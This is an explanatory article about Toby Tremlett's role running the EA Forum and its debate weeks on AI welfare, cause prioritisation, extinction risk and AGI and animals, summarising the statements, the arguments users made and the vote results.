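# Toby Tremlett and the EA Forum's debate weeks on AI

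## Who is Toby Tremlett, and how does an EA Forum debate week work?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with limited money and time. Some members put global health first, while others prioritize farmed animals or the risks of advanced AI. Much of the debate between them happens on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs. Users post essays and comments there and vote on one another's. The resulting score, called karma, helps determine whether a post stays on the front page.

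Toby Tremlett has worked on the Forum for CEA since November 2023. He organises events, including debate weeks, in which the front page shows one statement for seven days and users publicly place themselves on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. He ran four debate weeks between July 2024 and March 2026, three of them about AI or closely tied to it.

| Dates | Debate week | Statement (long ones paraphrased) |
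|---|---|---|
| 1–7 July 2024 | AI Welfare | "AI welfare should be an EA priority" |
| 7–13 October 2024 | Animal Welfare vs Global Health | An extra $100m would be better spent on animals than on human health |
| 17–23 March 2025 | Existential Choices | On the margin, lowering the risk of our extinction beats improving the futures in which we survive |
| 23–29 March 2026 | AGI & Animals | "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll probably go well for animals" |

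AI welfare here means what could be good or bad for digital minds themselves. A digital mind is one that runs on a computer. "On the margin" refers to where the next person or unit of money would do the most good, given what others already do. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

### From content manager to Product Lead

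According to his Forum profile, Tremlett studied philosophy at the University of Warwick and then spent a couple of years writing and editing for EA projects. He also helped run Amplify Creative Grants, a programme to encourage podcasts and YouTube projects that do some good, and counts the podcast *How I Learned to Love Shrimp* as its biggest success. CEA then hired him as a content manager. In the comments under *Hello from the new Content Manager at CEA*, he explained that good ideas were going unused because his only colleague on content could not do everything.

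Tremlett took over the Forum and its moderation team from Sarah Cheng (2026), who announced the handover on 27 July in *Moving on from the EA Forum*, after leaving CEA for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. By September his profile listed his title as EA Forum Product Lead. He took over a small operation. Cheng put CEA's staff time on the Forum at about five full-time posts before the cuts of 2025, about two after them, and a little over one and a half in 2026.

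With so few staff, much of what Forum users see depends on Tremlett's judgement. He writes the EA Newsletter, which passed 60,000 subscribers in 2025, and compiles the Forum Digest, a regular selection of posts. He "curates" posts that he thinks deserve more readers. He also makes moderation decisions, takes feature requests, and chooses event themes and which writers to invite. Users' votes only partly determine his choices. The statement for March 2026 grew out of a proposal that had come third in a poll of users, as he acknowledged in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (2026).

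He also has a lot of influence over what writing the Forum accepts. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026), published on 7 May 2026, sets rules for text that large language models (LLMs) write. Francis, a fellow moderator, wrote the first draft. The two decided against a ban because some authors find the models helpful and some readers don't mind the result. They also decided against leaving the matter to karma, because a generated post can look good until the reader is halfway through and notices that it contains hardly any ideas. As a compromise, they required authors to disclose their use of AI at the top of a post. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a Forum user, objected that readers would take a notice there as a warning about something bad. Tremlett replied that the rule was partly meant to make AI drafting slightly less attractive.

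The rule lasted eight weeks. Authors who had used no AI, or had used it only for research, added needless disclosures, while others passed off low-effort generated posts as heavily edited. Since 3 July a detector called Pangram has scanned every post, but not comments, and the Forum labels each post partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unlabelled. The change spares honest authors the needless disclosures, but the label still depends on whether a person or an AI wrote the words. Brad West, another user, had questioned judging posts that way in a reply to NickLaing, a commenter who wanted to be told whenever a model had written much of a post. A person can put an AI's bad reasoning into their own words, and a detector of AI prose won't flag it.

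### How a debate week runs

The debate week format took shape at an online staff retreat in early 2024. A forerunner, the AI Pause Debate, ran in September 2023, before Tremlett arrived. It produced 29 posts and had no vote. In *All Forum events I've been involved in retrospective* (2025), a review he first wrote for colleagues, Tremlett wrote that the aim was to make particular discussions happen. He wanted long comment chains in which somebody changes their mind, and posts that respond to other posts.

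Each debate week starts with a statement, which also prompts most of the complaints. Tremlett consults experts and reads papers before settling the wording, but readers still find flaws in it. After the first week, he concluded in his *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective* (2024) that the next statement should be either unambiguous and empirical or clear and about values. He leaned towards an empirical statement because he thought EAs would probably turn a question of values into an empirical one anyway.

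Next he posts an announcement with definitions, a reading list and questions that might sway a reader either way. Then he writes to possible authors. Anyone can post under the week's tag, and posts don't have to argue for a side. They can be book reviews, for example, or lists of cruxes, the beliefs on which a person's overall opinion depends. But the invitations matter a lot. Six of the seven posts that reached 50 karma in the first week came from people he had approached. Finding authors is slow work because only a few of the people he contacts write anything.

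On the Monday, the slider appears in a banner across the front page. Logged-in users drag their icon to a point on the line and can move it as often as they like during the week. Other people's positions are hidden until the user clicks to see them. Tremlett explained in *Announcing AI Welfare Debate Week* (2024) that some users would not want the Forum's opinion to bias their own. But users can still look before they vote, so the several hundred votes can't be assumed to be independent judgements.

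Each icon carries its owner's name, whereas an earlier slider for another Forum event was anonymous. Will Howard, Tremlett's colleague, explained the change in a comment on their joint post, *DIY debate week* (2025). He said users would want to see where people they recognised stood, and would take their own vote more seriously if others could see it. In October 2024, for instance, anyone could see that the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had placed himself about a third of the way along the line, on the global health side. When a user asked for a confidential option, Howard declined because he thought people would choose it simply because it took the least effort. He said anyone who really wanted secrecy could open an anonymous account. That is a reasonable option for people determined to hide their vote, but the policy probably still loses some votes from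 people who hold an unpopular view and work for an organisation with a stake in the question.

The first week drew so many votes that the icons overlapped and hid the distribution. For October 2024, Tremlett added a histogram and, more importantly, a box where voters could explain their votes. The explanation appears when a reader hovers over the voter's icon, and in a discussion thread where others can reply. He recommended cutting or reworking a ranking of "most influential posts", which few people had used. From March 2025, each comment in the thread also showed how strongly its author had voted and whether they had changed their vote since.

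That month he also tried a symposium, a written discussion at a fixed time. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) announced it for 3 to 5 pm on the opening Monday and listed MacAskill, Tyler John, Michael St Jules, Andreas Mogensen and Greg Colbourn as guests. Users could post questions in advance, and the guests would answer them and argue with one another and with anyone else who took part. The post drew 145 comments. Tremlett considered the symposium a clear success, though laborious to organise, and held another in March 2026.

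In April 2025 the team made the slider available to all users, who can now put one or more in a post, each with its own statement and labels. Tremlett and Howard launched the feature with a DIY Debate Week, from 28 April to 4 May, in which users made the polls and the Forum team promoted the ones it liked. Tremlett wanted to know whether voting would still lead to conversation when he didn't choose the question. By August, in *Using the EA Forum's Poll Feature* (2025), he was recommending polls to authors because the prompt to explain a vote had been "surprisingly effective" at producing comments.

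The debate slider is a single line, so it can't show separately how much a user agrees and how sure they are. Tremlett has heard this criticism often enough to joke about it. His April Fools' post *Forum feature update* (2026) announced sliders with two axes, then three, and finally a four-dimensional cube with a webcam lie detector. One reader replied that they would quite like to have the two-axis version.

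In *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), Tremlett defined "probably" in the debate statement as a 70% chance. A reader named Zach pointed out that someone who put the chance at 60% should then simply disagree and someone at 80% should agree, which left the middle of the line with no clear meaning. Zach suggested a scale from 0% to 100% instead. Tremlett preferred a fix that needed no new code and said he would delete "probably" unless he heard otherwise. Without the word, a slightly positive vote could express doubt more naturally, but two users with the same opinion may still put their icons in different places.

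### What makes a good topic

In January 2026 Tremlett invited users to propose the next debate statement, a reward they had earned by giving to the Donation Election, the Forum's yearly vote on which charities share a common fund. In *Propose a debate topic*, Tremlett (2026), who had run three debate weeks, advised choosing a topic on which the average reader has no knee-jerk opinion and a statement that will split the Forum. He added that finding such a statement takes some care, because Forum users share a number of opinions that most people would find weird. He also said the organiser should think the subject important but have no strong view on it, because it is very hard not to frame a debate in a leading way.

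Tremlett gives the week on animals and global health, the only one of the four not tied to AI, as an example of how the second condition can nearly fail. In *Announcing Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week*, Tremlett (2024) explains that he put an exact sum in the debate statement because the first week's wording had been too vague, and chose a large one so that users would think about projects on the scale of a major foundation. For comparison, he cited an estimated $91m a year in total donations to farmed animal advocacy in the United States, and the $627m that the Against Malaria Foundation had raised since 2005. Voters were to imagine a new trust that could spend the money at any speed, but only on one of the two causes. They could also count indirect effects. For example, someone who cared mainly about AI could vote for global health because they wanted people to be better off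 before AI transformed the economy.

The vote had 564 participants, and their mean position was 0.70 on a scale from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement). The 146 who left a comment averaged 0.72. On the second day, Howard (2024), in *What are the strongest arguments for the side you voted against*, called the debate one-sided and asked for help with the other side. He suspected the wording was the cause, because a question about extra money lets people vote strongly for animals if that cause looks more cost-effective at present, without believing it always will be. Howard had voted that way himself.

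The Forum user weeatquince (2024) gave a different explanation in *weeatquince's Quick takes*. Animal charities feel short of money and seem to get more of it from EA donors, so their staff had more reason than people in global health to spend the week writing posts. Both explanations are plausible, and neither requires that readers weighed the arguments and decided in favor of animals. The 0.70 describes the people who took part that week and should not be taken as the opinion of the movement.

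Tremlett judged that the week had come "somewhat close" to too much agreement, and that a different statement would probably have changed more minds. He gave no count of changed minds. On most of the measures he did collect, the October week was the best of the first three by a wide margin. Seventeen of its 25 posts passed 50 karma, against seven of 29 in the AI welfare week and three of 14 in the extinction week. Its posts drew 814 comments, compared with 221 for the AI welfare week and 457 for the extinction week. Over that week and the next two, people spent nearly 18% of their time on the Forum on its posts, while neither of the other weeks reached 5%. Topics on which people already have opinions therefore seem to draw more comments. In his 2025 review, Tremlett said he would rather have topics on which people could change their minds, even if that meant somewhat less engagement.

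Tremlett also had trouble with the third condition. Some people told him that the debate was too combative, and that it was unwise to display such a controversial part of effective altruism in public. He agreed about the combativeness. To the second objection, he answered that the movement's views on animals were an important fact about it, and that this was one of his reasons for holding the week. That motive means he was not quite neutral about the topic, even if he was neutral about the answer. His reading list opened with a post arguing that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of EA causes, should spend most of its budget for beings alive today on animals. Michael St Jules supplied Open Philanthropy's reply in the comments, and Tremlett promised the same day to link to it.

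## What did AI Welfare Debate Week ask, and what did it show?

Tremlett ran his first debate week from 1 to 7 July 2024, asking users how far they agreed that "AI welfare should be an EA priority". In the announcement, he wrote that the question mattered partly because digital minds may be far easier to create than humans. If their welfare matters about as much as ours, most of the beings whose interests count morally could one day be digital. He also thought there might be only decades, or less, to argue against creating digital minds at all, and perhaps not much longer to argue for their rights if someone does create them.

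Tremlett also said he was less interested in familiar arguments that one cause should dominate EA funding. He didn't want users to spend too much of the week on whether AI will ever be sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain, although they would have to decide how to deal with the uncertainty. Many authors wrote about sentience anyway. The EA Forum's *AI Welfare Debate Week (2024)* page lists 29 posts from the week, excluding Tremlett's notices about the event, and 15 of them mention consciousness or sentience in the title. Some of those are about what would follow if AI were sentient, but it is hard to see how authors could have avoided the subject, since on most views an AI that can't experience anything has no welfare to protect.

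### Tremlett's own doubts

On the opening morning, Tremlett (2024), in *My current takes on AI Welfare*, weakly disagreed with the statement because he couldn't tell whether work on AI welfare would do good or harm. A major reason was that he doubted anyone could find out, even in principle, whether a digital mind is conscious. He accepts that animals may be conscious because they behave like conscious humans in many ways and share an evolutionary history with us. AI systems develop under very different incentives, such as acting in ways that people prefer, so an AI might behave like a conscious being without being one. His view also partly depended on his belief that the philosophy of mind doesn't make much progress.

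He also thought that success could be disastrous. If campaigners persuaded the world to value AI systems that feel nothing, people would spend resources on them that could have helped humans and animals. In the long run, the world might fill up with machines that claim to be happy but feel no happiness.

Finally, he doubted that EA work would make much difference. If the AI systems people use every day act as if they were conscious and form close relationships with their users, he thought the public would probably come to care about them without researchers' help. If only research can reveal the signs of consciousness, he expected it to have little effect on a public that had already made up its mind. This argument depends on two more of his cruxes: that AI welfare has to be popular before anyone will enforce it, and that research that takes a while to explain won't inspire a popular movement.

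Jonas Hallgren, a Forum user, replied that researchers could persuade AI companies and governments to adopt tests for consciousness, much as they had with safety tests, without needing to persuade the public. Tremlett expected companies to lose interest once the tests became costly, and thought legislators would then want to see public support, as they do when farming interests oppose an animal welfare law. Hallgren thought that expert opinion could reach the public over time, and gave the improving quality of the AI safety debate as an example. By that afternoon Tremlett had said that he would move his icon to a slightly less sceptical position, and that he didn't endorse his own level of scepticism.

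Later in the week Bradford Saad, a philosopher of mind, disputed the crux about philosophy. He thought his field made a lot of progress, but outsiders had trouble seeing it and only a small percentage of the work was directly relevant to AI welfare. If he is right, questions about AI welfare have few answers partly because few people have looked for them, which would be a reason to fund the work.

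### How much is a priority?

When Tremlett first mentioned his plans for the week, he said he wanted a statement clear enough that people wouldn't spend most of the debate arguing about what it meant. In a footnote to the announcement, he defined an EA priority as a cause that should get 5% of unrestricted talent and 5% of unrestricted funding, where "unrestricted" meant open to EA-style reasoning about which causes matter most. Much of the criticism that week was about this footnote.

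A user named Jason pointed out that the 5% was hard to interpret without knowing how much of EA's talent and money is unrestricted. If 10% is unrestricted, the statement would give AI welfare 0.5% of the total, making it a minor cause. If 90% is, AI welfare would get 4.5%, making it a considerable one.

Estimates of the sum also varied. The user finm put it at about $10m if the money had to be spent by the end of 2025, and added that finding ways to spend that much so soon might be very hard, even for someone who thought more work on AI welfare was highly valuable. JWS, another user, took 5% of an estimated $980.8m in total EA funding for 2023 and got about $49m a year. The two figures are compatible if about a fifth of EA money is unrestricted, but the footnote didn't give the share. In the *Discussion Thread* that Tremlett opened for voters to explain their votes, one voter noted that 5%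 was in the same range as existing spending on animal welfare, which seemed a bit high "given that animals exist and AIs don't".

A user named Leo raised the case of someone who strongly favours spending 3%. On a literal reading of the statement, this person rejects 5% and belongs at the far left of the line, next to people who would spend nothing. Tremlett suggested treating a half agreement as some percentage under 5%. Leo, who would have preferred a slider from 0% to 100%, objected that others could read a half agreement as support for 2.5%, or for 5% with some caveats. Tremlett's suggestion would also place someone who rejected the statement, as he had defined it, on the side that agreed with it.

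Tremlett accepted most of the criticism. He explained that money is unrestricted if donors allocate it by roughly impartial reasoning about consequences. A foundation that only supports aid charities wouldn't count, even if it happened to give to an EA one. He called the missing timescale an oversight and said he might have chosen the next year or the next decade. NickLaing thought that 1% or 2% was enough to make something a priority. Tremlett conceded that "Top EA Priority" might have been more accurate, or that he could have asked whether AI welfare should be *more* of a priority, with strong agreement meaning that its funding and talent should triple. But 340 people had already voted, and he thought changing the question would be unfair to them. He asked users to explain their interpretation in the discussion thread instead. This was probably the best he could do by then, but people were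 still voting on somewhat different questions.

### What the main posts argued

*Digital Minds*, by the philosophers Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, had the highest karma of the posts on the Forum's list. They argued for more research and didn't discuss the 5%. They thought it unlikely that the AI systems of the time were conscious, and noted that on some theories no computer could be, but they considered the philosophy too uncertain to dismiss the possibility. They cited the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested a 5–10% chance that current language models were conscious and at least a 25% chance that digital minds would exist within a decade. Software is easy to copy, so the population of digital minds could grow very quickly, and a mind running on fast hardware might live through many lifetimes in a few hours.

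Mogensen and colleagues warned that people who mistake digital minds for tools could cause suffering on an enormous scale, even if most people cared about digital minds in principle, as has happened with farmed animals. Training might matter most for digital minds' welfare because it takes so much computing, yet people who are polite to a chatbot may never think about how its developers train it. People who mistake tools for minds, on the other hand, would waste effort and might make AI harder to keep safe.

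The three philosophers were more hopeful than Tremlett about finding answers. Researchers can look inside a system for properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness, and even modestly reducing uncertainty would help. Developers could also avoid some unclear cases by building systems with all of these properties or none. Researchers had much less evidence for judging whether an experience would be pleasant or unpleasant for a machine.

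Lucius Caviola, who surveys attitudes to AI sentience, wrote two posts about how society might respond. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* (Caviola, 2024) described a conflict between protecting AIs and protecting people from them. If AIs owned their labour, human incomes could fall dramatically. If every AI had a vote, AIs could soon outvote humans, because they are easy to copy. But if AIs have moral status and want to be free, keeping them under control would be something like slavery.

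Developers might try to avoid the conflict by building AIs that only want to serve, but Caviola expected some to build other kinds too. A desire for autonomy could emerge by accident from training on human data, and many customers may want companions with real feelings. On some moral views, creating contented servants would still be wrong. He thought slowing AI development would help both safety and welfare, though the United States might then fall behind China.

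One reader doubted that an AI that acts like a human would want what humans want, and had no qualms about wiping the memory of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Caviola agreed that AIs might only pretend to have preferences. Another reader cited the researcher Carl Shulman, who had argued that an AI takeover could be bad for other AIs too, because the AI in charge would create whatever AIs suited its purposes, including ones that suffer. If so, preventing a takeover would also protect digital minds, and the two goals would conflict less than they first seem to.

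In *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict*, Caviola (2024) predicted that people would disagree a lot about AI rights. Companies could lose a lot of money if AIs gained rights, while people with AI friends might feel strongly that those friends deserve protection. In a US survey he cited, 38% favoured giving AIs some legal rights and more than half were against. He expected companies to look after the AIs that customers talk to and neglect the ones working out of sight, much as people love their pets and overlook factory farms. He recommended introducing rights gradually because it is easier to add them than to take them back.

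### Can AI welfare wait?

Zach Stein-Perlman, a Forum user, agreed that digital minds are extremely important but thought that ordinary AI safety work was the best way to help them. He estimated that the future could be worth far more than 10⁶⁰ happy human lives if humanity survives and spreads through space, while near-term AI suffering would amount to far less than 10²⁰. Raising the chance of that future by one part in 10⁴⁰ would therefore matter more than all the near-term suffering. He thought people could work out how to treat digital minds later, before deciding what to do with the rest of the universe. The argument assumes that early mistakes don't become permanent, which Stein-Perlman identified as the questionable part.

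Other users described ways mistakes might become permanent. A small group controlling obedient AI could decide the future without caring whether they got it right, and their AI advisers would only help with what they asked for. Rival powers racing to claim space might also choose their values in a hurry. Stein-Perlman thought both unlikely but said he couldn't easily explain this intuition.

In the discussion thread, the user trammell gave a different reason to act early. People might build a future that is very comfortable for themselves but never create the happy digital minds that could have made it far better. Suppose a donor can either lower the risk of extinction or increase the share of future resources that goes to such minds. A bigger future makes both options proportionally more valuable, so its size is no reason to prefer safety work. This seems a good answer to Stein-Perlman's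 argument from enormous numbers. It leaves open which of the two the donor can actually influence, and trammell admitted to having almost no idea which projects on AI welfare would be best.

*Is AI welfare work puntable*, a later Forum post, takes a position between these. Its author thinks a long and careful period of reflection might correct early errors, but that it's fairly likely no such period will happen. The author therefore concludes that the possibility of one makes present work a few times less valuable, rather than hundreds or thousands of times. The post recommends building up the field now and leaving most of the hard philosophy until much more capable AI can help.

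### JWS's objection

Late on the last evening, JWS argued that hardly anyone had defended the statement as Tremlett had defined it. JWS applied the 5% to people as well as money. Nearly 9,000 people had taken Giving What We Can's lifetime pledge to donate part of their income, and 5% of them would be about 449 people working on AI welfare. Unless new staff and donors appeared, other causes would have to give up those people and the $49m.

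JWS thought a shift of this size needed a strong case, and that the week's posts mostly offered possibilities, such as that AIs could soon have an outsized impact or that most future minds might be digital. Arguments about what we should do *if* digital minds are coming still need to be backed by reasons to think they are. JWS didn't accept precaution as a substitute, because people can appeal to it about almost any hypothetical danger. JWS thought voters should lean towards disagreement until someone made the case, but was still happy for EAs to fund a few researchers.

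One commenter pointed out that the staffing estimate was too high, since many pledgers are retired or earn money to give away. The commenter used survey data to estimate that about 1,300 people worked at EA organisations. Five percent would be around 67 people, or 114 if the count included people doing similar work elsewhere. Another commenter suggested starting with $5–10m and spending more only as good opportunities appeared. JWS agreed that the change could be gradual.

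Derek Shiller, who had written a post for the week, also thought 5% was hard to defend. He thought the field didn't have enough people or a clear enough strategy to absorb $50m a year, and that so much money could make things worse. But he thought JWS was asking for too much proof. He argued that if a problem may be huge and we may be able to do something about it, we already have some reason to prioritize it, and that prevention is better than repair. He wished that campaigners had opposed intensive animal farming in the 1930s, before it became established. He also said that nobody had told a very clear story of how AI would escape control and kill everyone, yet EAs worked on AI safety anyway. JWS replied that the lack of a clear story should count against AI safety too.

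JWS was right about the statement as defined, and even Shiller, who thinks AI welfare is important, didn't defend the 5%. The two were closer on whether the field deserved more than it was getting, which JWS thought possible.

### What the vote recorded

Tremlett had aimed for 50 participants, counting anyone who voted, commented or posted. In his review of the week, he reported 558 voters and 28 posts. He had also hoped that 25 people would move their icon by at least a quarter of the scale, and 53 did, about one voter in ten. He took this as success at changing minds. Some people did reconsider, but a post, a comment or the 5% footnote could have prompted them.

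The "most influential posts" ranking should have helped to settle this. When a user moved their icon, the Forum asked which of the week's posts had influenced them. Each post they named got points based on how far they had moved, and only a user's largest move counted for each post. Posts also had their own slider, and anyone who changed their vote there automatically cited that post.

Only 30 users cited anything, so a few large vote changes could move a post far up the ranking. Tremlett's own announcement came second, although he thought it shouldn't have been ranked. The slider inside posts may have contributed, since anyone who changed their vote while reading the announcement would have credited it unintentionally. Tremlett thought the order would have been more sensible if every change of mind had counted for the same number of points.

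Tremlett published the final votes as a histogram and called them "quite nicely distributed", but he gave no average. Even with an average, it would be hard to tell what voters thought, because a vote near the middle could mean uncertainty, support for a smaller share or a different reading of "unrestricted".

The week didn't clearly increase total use of the Forum. People spent 127 hours on the debate week's posts, 11.6% of all the time they spent on the site that week, but average daily use was higher the week after. New sign-ups rose only slightly, and there was no clear increase in private messages. The week also prompted at least one event elsewhere, a meetup of about half a dozen people on empathy and AI welfare. When its organiser described an AI that might be developing sentience, nearly everyone wanted to destroy it immediately.

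### AI welfare in 2025 and 2026

Support for the field has grown since the debate week, though nothing suggests that the week caused this. When Tremlett announced it, a commenter noted that Good Ventures, a foundation that funds Open Philanthropy's grants, had reportedly decided to stop funding work on artificial sentience. By the end of 2025 it appeared to be open to such work again, according to The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*. That year, *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (Freitas-Groff, 2025) announced a consortium, led by the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, to fund research and applied projects. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered fellowships and typical grants of $50,000 to $2m, and described the small number of people in the field as its main bottleneck. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI companies, had both hired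 people to work on these questions in the preceding year. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (zdgroff, 2026) asked for more research on what makes an experience good or bad for an AI, a topic that Mogensen and colleagues had called neglected two years earlier. Spending is still small, at perhaps a fiftieth to a hundredth of spending on AI safety, according to *Is AI welfare work puntable*. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $400m in AI safety spending in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. At that ratio, AI welfare probably remains well short of the 5% that Forum users voted on.

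## What did the 2025 and 2026 weeks ask about extinction, the long-term future and animals?

For Existential Choices Debate Week, from 17 to 23 March 2025, Tremlett asked users whether to help the long-term future by making our extinction less likely or by making the future better if we survive. In *Announcing*, he explained that EAs were talking less about longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to how the distant future goes. People who mainly want to prevent extinction can just say so, without appealing to a philosophy. But Tremlett thought that if EAs stopped discussing longtermism, they would also stop discussing projects that neither prevent extinction nor follow from common-sense morality. Some people were already trying to start such projects, for example on how to govern a world with AGI, and he wanted users to consider whether this work was a distraction or a necessity.

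### What counted as extinction

Tremlett defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, including digital minds. If conscious AIs killed every human and went on to live good lives, that would count as survival. A permanent dictatorship or a future full of suffering would also count as survival, so work to prevent either one counted as improving the future. He also ruled that improvements had to come from something other than preventing extinction. Otherwise, someone who thought preventing extinction was the best way to improve the future would have had to vote in the middle.

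The definitions were hardest to apply to AI takeover. One commenter thought more people should work on preventing a takeover, but guessed that only about a third of takeovers would kill basically all humans, so their vote depended on whether the other two thirds counted as extinction. Another commenter pointed out that the same work might be the best way both to prevent extinction and to improve the future if we survive. A serious car crash, for instance, is worth avoiding both because you might die and because your life could be much worse if you survive.

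Tremlett considered a new wording but kept his own, partly because authors might already be relying on it. He told users to vote based on where they thought most of the work's value lay. Someone who wanted to prevent a takeover mainly to avoid extinction should agree with the statement, while someone who mainly wanted humans to keep democratic control of the future should disagree.

In a short post collected on the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* page, MacAskill wrote that he expected the word "extinction" to confuse people. An AI that killed everyone would usually survive them, so under Tremlett's definition most AI safety work was about improving the future rather than preventing extinction. MacAskill therefore doubted that many people who understood the debate statement would agree with it. He suggested comparing four goals instead: having a future at all, improving the futures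 that humans control, improving the futures that AIs control, and making human control more likely.

He was right about the confusion. In the week's *Discussion Thread*, William Kiely wrote that he had agreed fairly strongly, ignoring the footnote defining "our" because it completely changed the ordinary meaning of the statement. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that AI risk deserved the most attention, but disagreed with the statement because he followed the footnote. Another user asked him whether he had read the scale backwards. People who wanted more work on AI takeover could therefore either agree or disagree, depending on whether they followed the footnote.

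During the week, Tremlett considered changing the footnote so that a takeover by AIs that feel nothing would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that people would then need to agree on which AIs matter morally before they could agree on what counts as extinction.

Risk estimates also varied widely. At the symposium Tremlett hosted on the opening Monday, finm put the chance of extinction this century, as defined, at much less than 1%. MacAskill said perhaps 1–5%, but he included cases in which humans and most other mammals die this century and no species capable of technology ever evolves again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, said about 90% unless governments enforced a global ban on building superintelligence. He didn't think the AIs that replaced us would count as life or matter morally. Much of the gap between finm's and Colbourn's estimates comes from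 what they count as extinction, so it is hard to learn much from a vote that combines their answers.

### Can anyone improve the long-term future?

OscarD, a Forum user, opened the symposium's main argument by noting that far more people want to prevent extinction than want to steer the distant future. Work on extinction should therefore find more allies, while work on improving the future is more neglected. MacAskill thought the neglect mattered more than the allies. The US government values preventing one death at around $10m, so he calculated that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all by 0.1 percentage points. He didn't expect them to spend that much, but expected concern to grow as the risks became clearer. He saw almost no such latent interest in goals such as putting the resources beyond our solar system to good use.

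Tremlett doubted the calculation because officials designed the $10m figure for much smaller decisions. A government might spend far more to free a few hostages, and less on cheap ways to save lives. This is a reason to trust the figure less, but MacAskill's comparison holds as long as people care much more about extinction than about distant star systems, which they surely do.

It is harder to say whether the neglected work would achieve anything. Andreas Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, while changes to values and institutions may fade over time unless something locks them in. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, because AGI could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely or keep a ruler alive, and whoever settles a star system first may be able to defend it against anyone else. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction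 was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

MacAskill's other reason for optimism was that he had been wrong before. A decade earlier, he had been very sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and there was almost nowhere to work on it or donate. Years of research and new organisations changed that. His experience is a reason to fund some exploration, but his example is a field that succeeded, and other speculative fields may have made no progress.

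Many voters in the discussion thread weren't persuaded. NickLaing asked for an example of a project from 20 years earlier that had aimed at the distant future and still mattered. Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction but much less tractable. Tremlett favoured work on extinction partly because he thought it was more tractable. He was also uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond making sure there is one, because visions he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. Others thought survival might be bad. John Salter expected the far future, on its current course, to contain more bad than good, in which case preventing extinction would make things worse.

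### How much is survival worth?

OscarD also asked whether twice the resources would make a future twice as good. If so, a surviving civilisation could be very pleasant and still miss nearly all of its potential value, which is a strong reason to work on improving the future.

MacAskill tested this by imagining a society that has no war, has restored the natural world and lets people do almost anything they want, but never leaves the solar system. About 10²² stars are within reach, so if value rises in proportion to resources, this society achieves only about 1/10²² of what was possible. We should then be willing to give it up for a gamble that almost certainly ends in extinction, as long as the chance of ideal societies around every star was slightly better than one in 10²², which he found "wild". He was also unwilling to trade the society for a 10% chance of one 20 times the size and a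 90% chance of extinction, although the gamble has twice the expected value (0.1 × 20 = 2).

If value levels off instead, survival alone may give us most of the value of the best future, and preventing extinction looks better. So MacAskill's intuition here counts somewhat against his own side of the debate. He admitted that the views on which value levels off also have serious problems, and that no view excited him.

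Michael St Jules favoured improving the future for a different reason. He sees no benefit in creating happy people for their own sake, but wants the people who will exist to have good lives. On this view, preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions who would have died in it, while improving the future could benefit far more people among their descendants. Mogensen replied with an example involving four possible people. Each number represents how well a person's life goes, and a dash means that the person never exists.

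| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Person 2 | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Person 3 | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Person 4 | – | 2 | – | – |

B seems clearly better than A, since it avoids a miserable life and adds two good ones. B and C have the same number of people at the same levels, so they should be equally good. C and D have the same three people and the same total of 9, so anyone who adds up welfare should think D is as good as C. (Mogensen wrote that D's total was higher, but his argument also works if the totals are equal.) If B is better than A, D must be too. But D only adds a happy person to A, and St Jules thinks adding a happy person doesn't make an outcome better. To keep his view, he would have to deny that B is better than A.

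St Jules found the example "pretty compelling" as an argument against ranking outcomes on a single scale. He kept his view because he cares first about what is better or worse for particular individuals and thinks an overall ranking may not matter much.

### Was the question worth a week?

Forum user jackva, who advises wealthy donors outside EA, liked several earlier debate weeks but thought this one could do harm. Jackva argued that settling the question would change little, because few projects clearly serve only one of the two goals. Jackva also thought that publicly weighing extinction against other concerns could make EAs look out of touch with more than 95% of the people trying to do good.

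Tremlett replied that he chose topics to help people inside the movement examine their assumptions, and didn't think of debate weeks as publicity. Jackva answered that the banner still signals what EAs consider important, and that critics had quoted the Forum before. Tremlett doubted that critics distinguish a banner from an ordinary post, and said they could probably find whatever they wanted on the Forum. He also thought the distinction under debate could matter to someone choosing a career or a grant within AI safety, which is a large field.

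Some comments in the discussion thread support jackva. Peter Wildeford and Cotton-Barratt each said that a lot of work affects both goals. Another contributor looked for activities that mainly improve the future and thought they had less leverage than activities that serve both goals. One exception, raised by a commenter on the announcement, is work on digital sentience, which has little effect on extinction but could greatly affect how good the future is.

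Tremlett published the final vote in the week's highlights post, *Best of*, as an image, without numbers. An average would have been hard to interpret because people understood "extinction" so differently.

### Two vetoed topics

Forum users got to choose the topic for the March 2026 debate week as a reward for their donations. Tremlett (2026), in *Vote on our next debate week (CLOSED)*, listed ten proposals and promised to use the one with the most karma on 2 February. The winner, with 59 points, was that countering democratic backsliding is now more urgent than traditional longtermist concerns. The second, with 36, was that policy work on AI safety is currently more effective than technical alignment, the attempt to build AI that reliably does what people want. The third, with 28, was that a world where AI goes well for humans will by default go well for other sentient beings.

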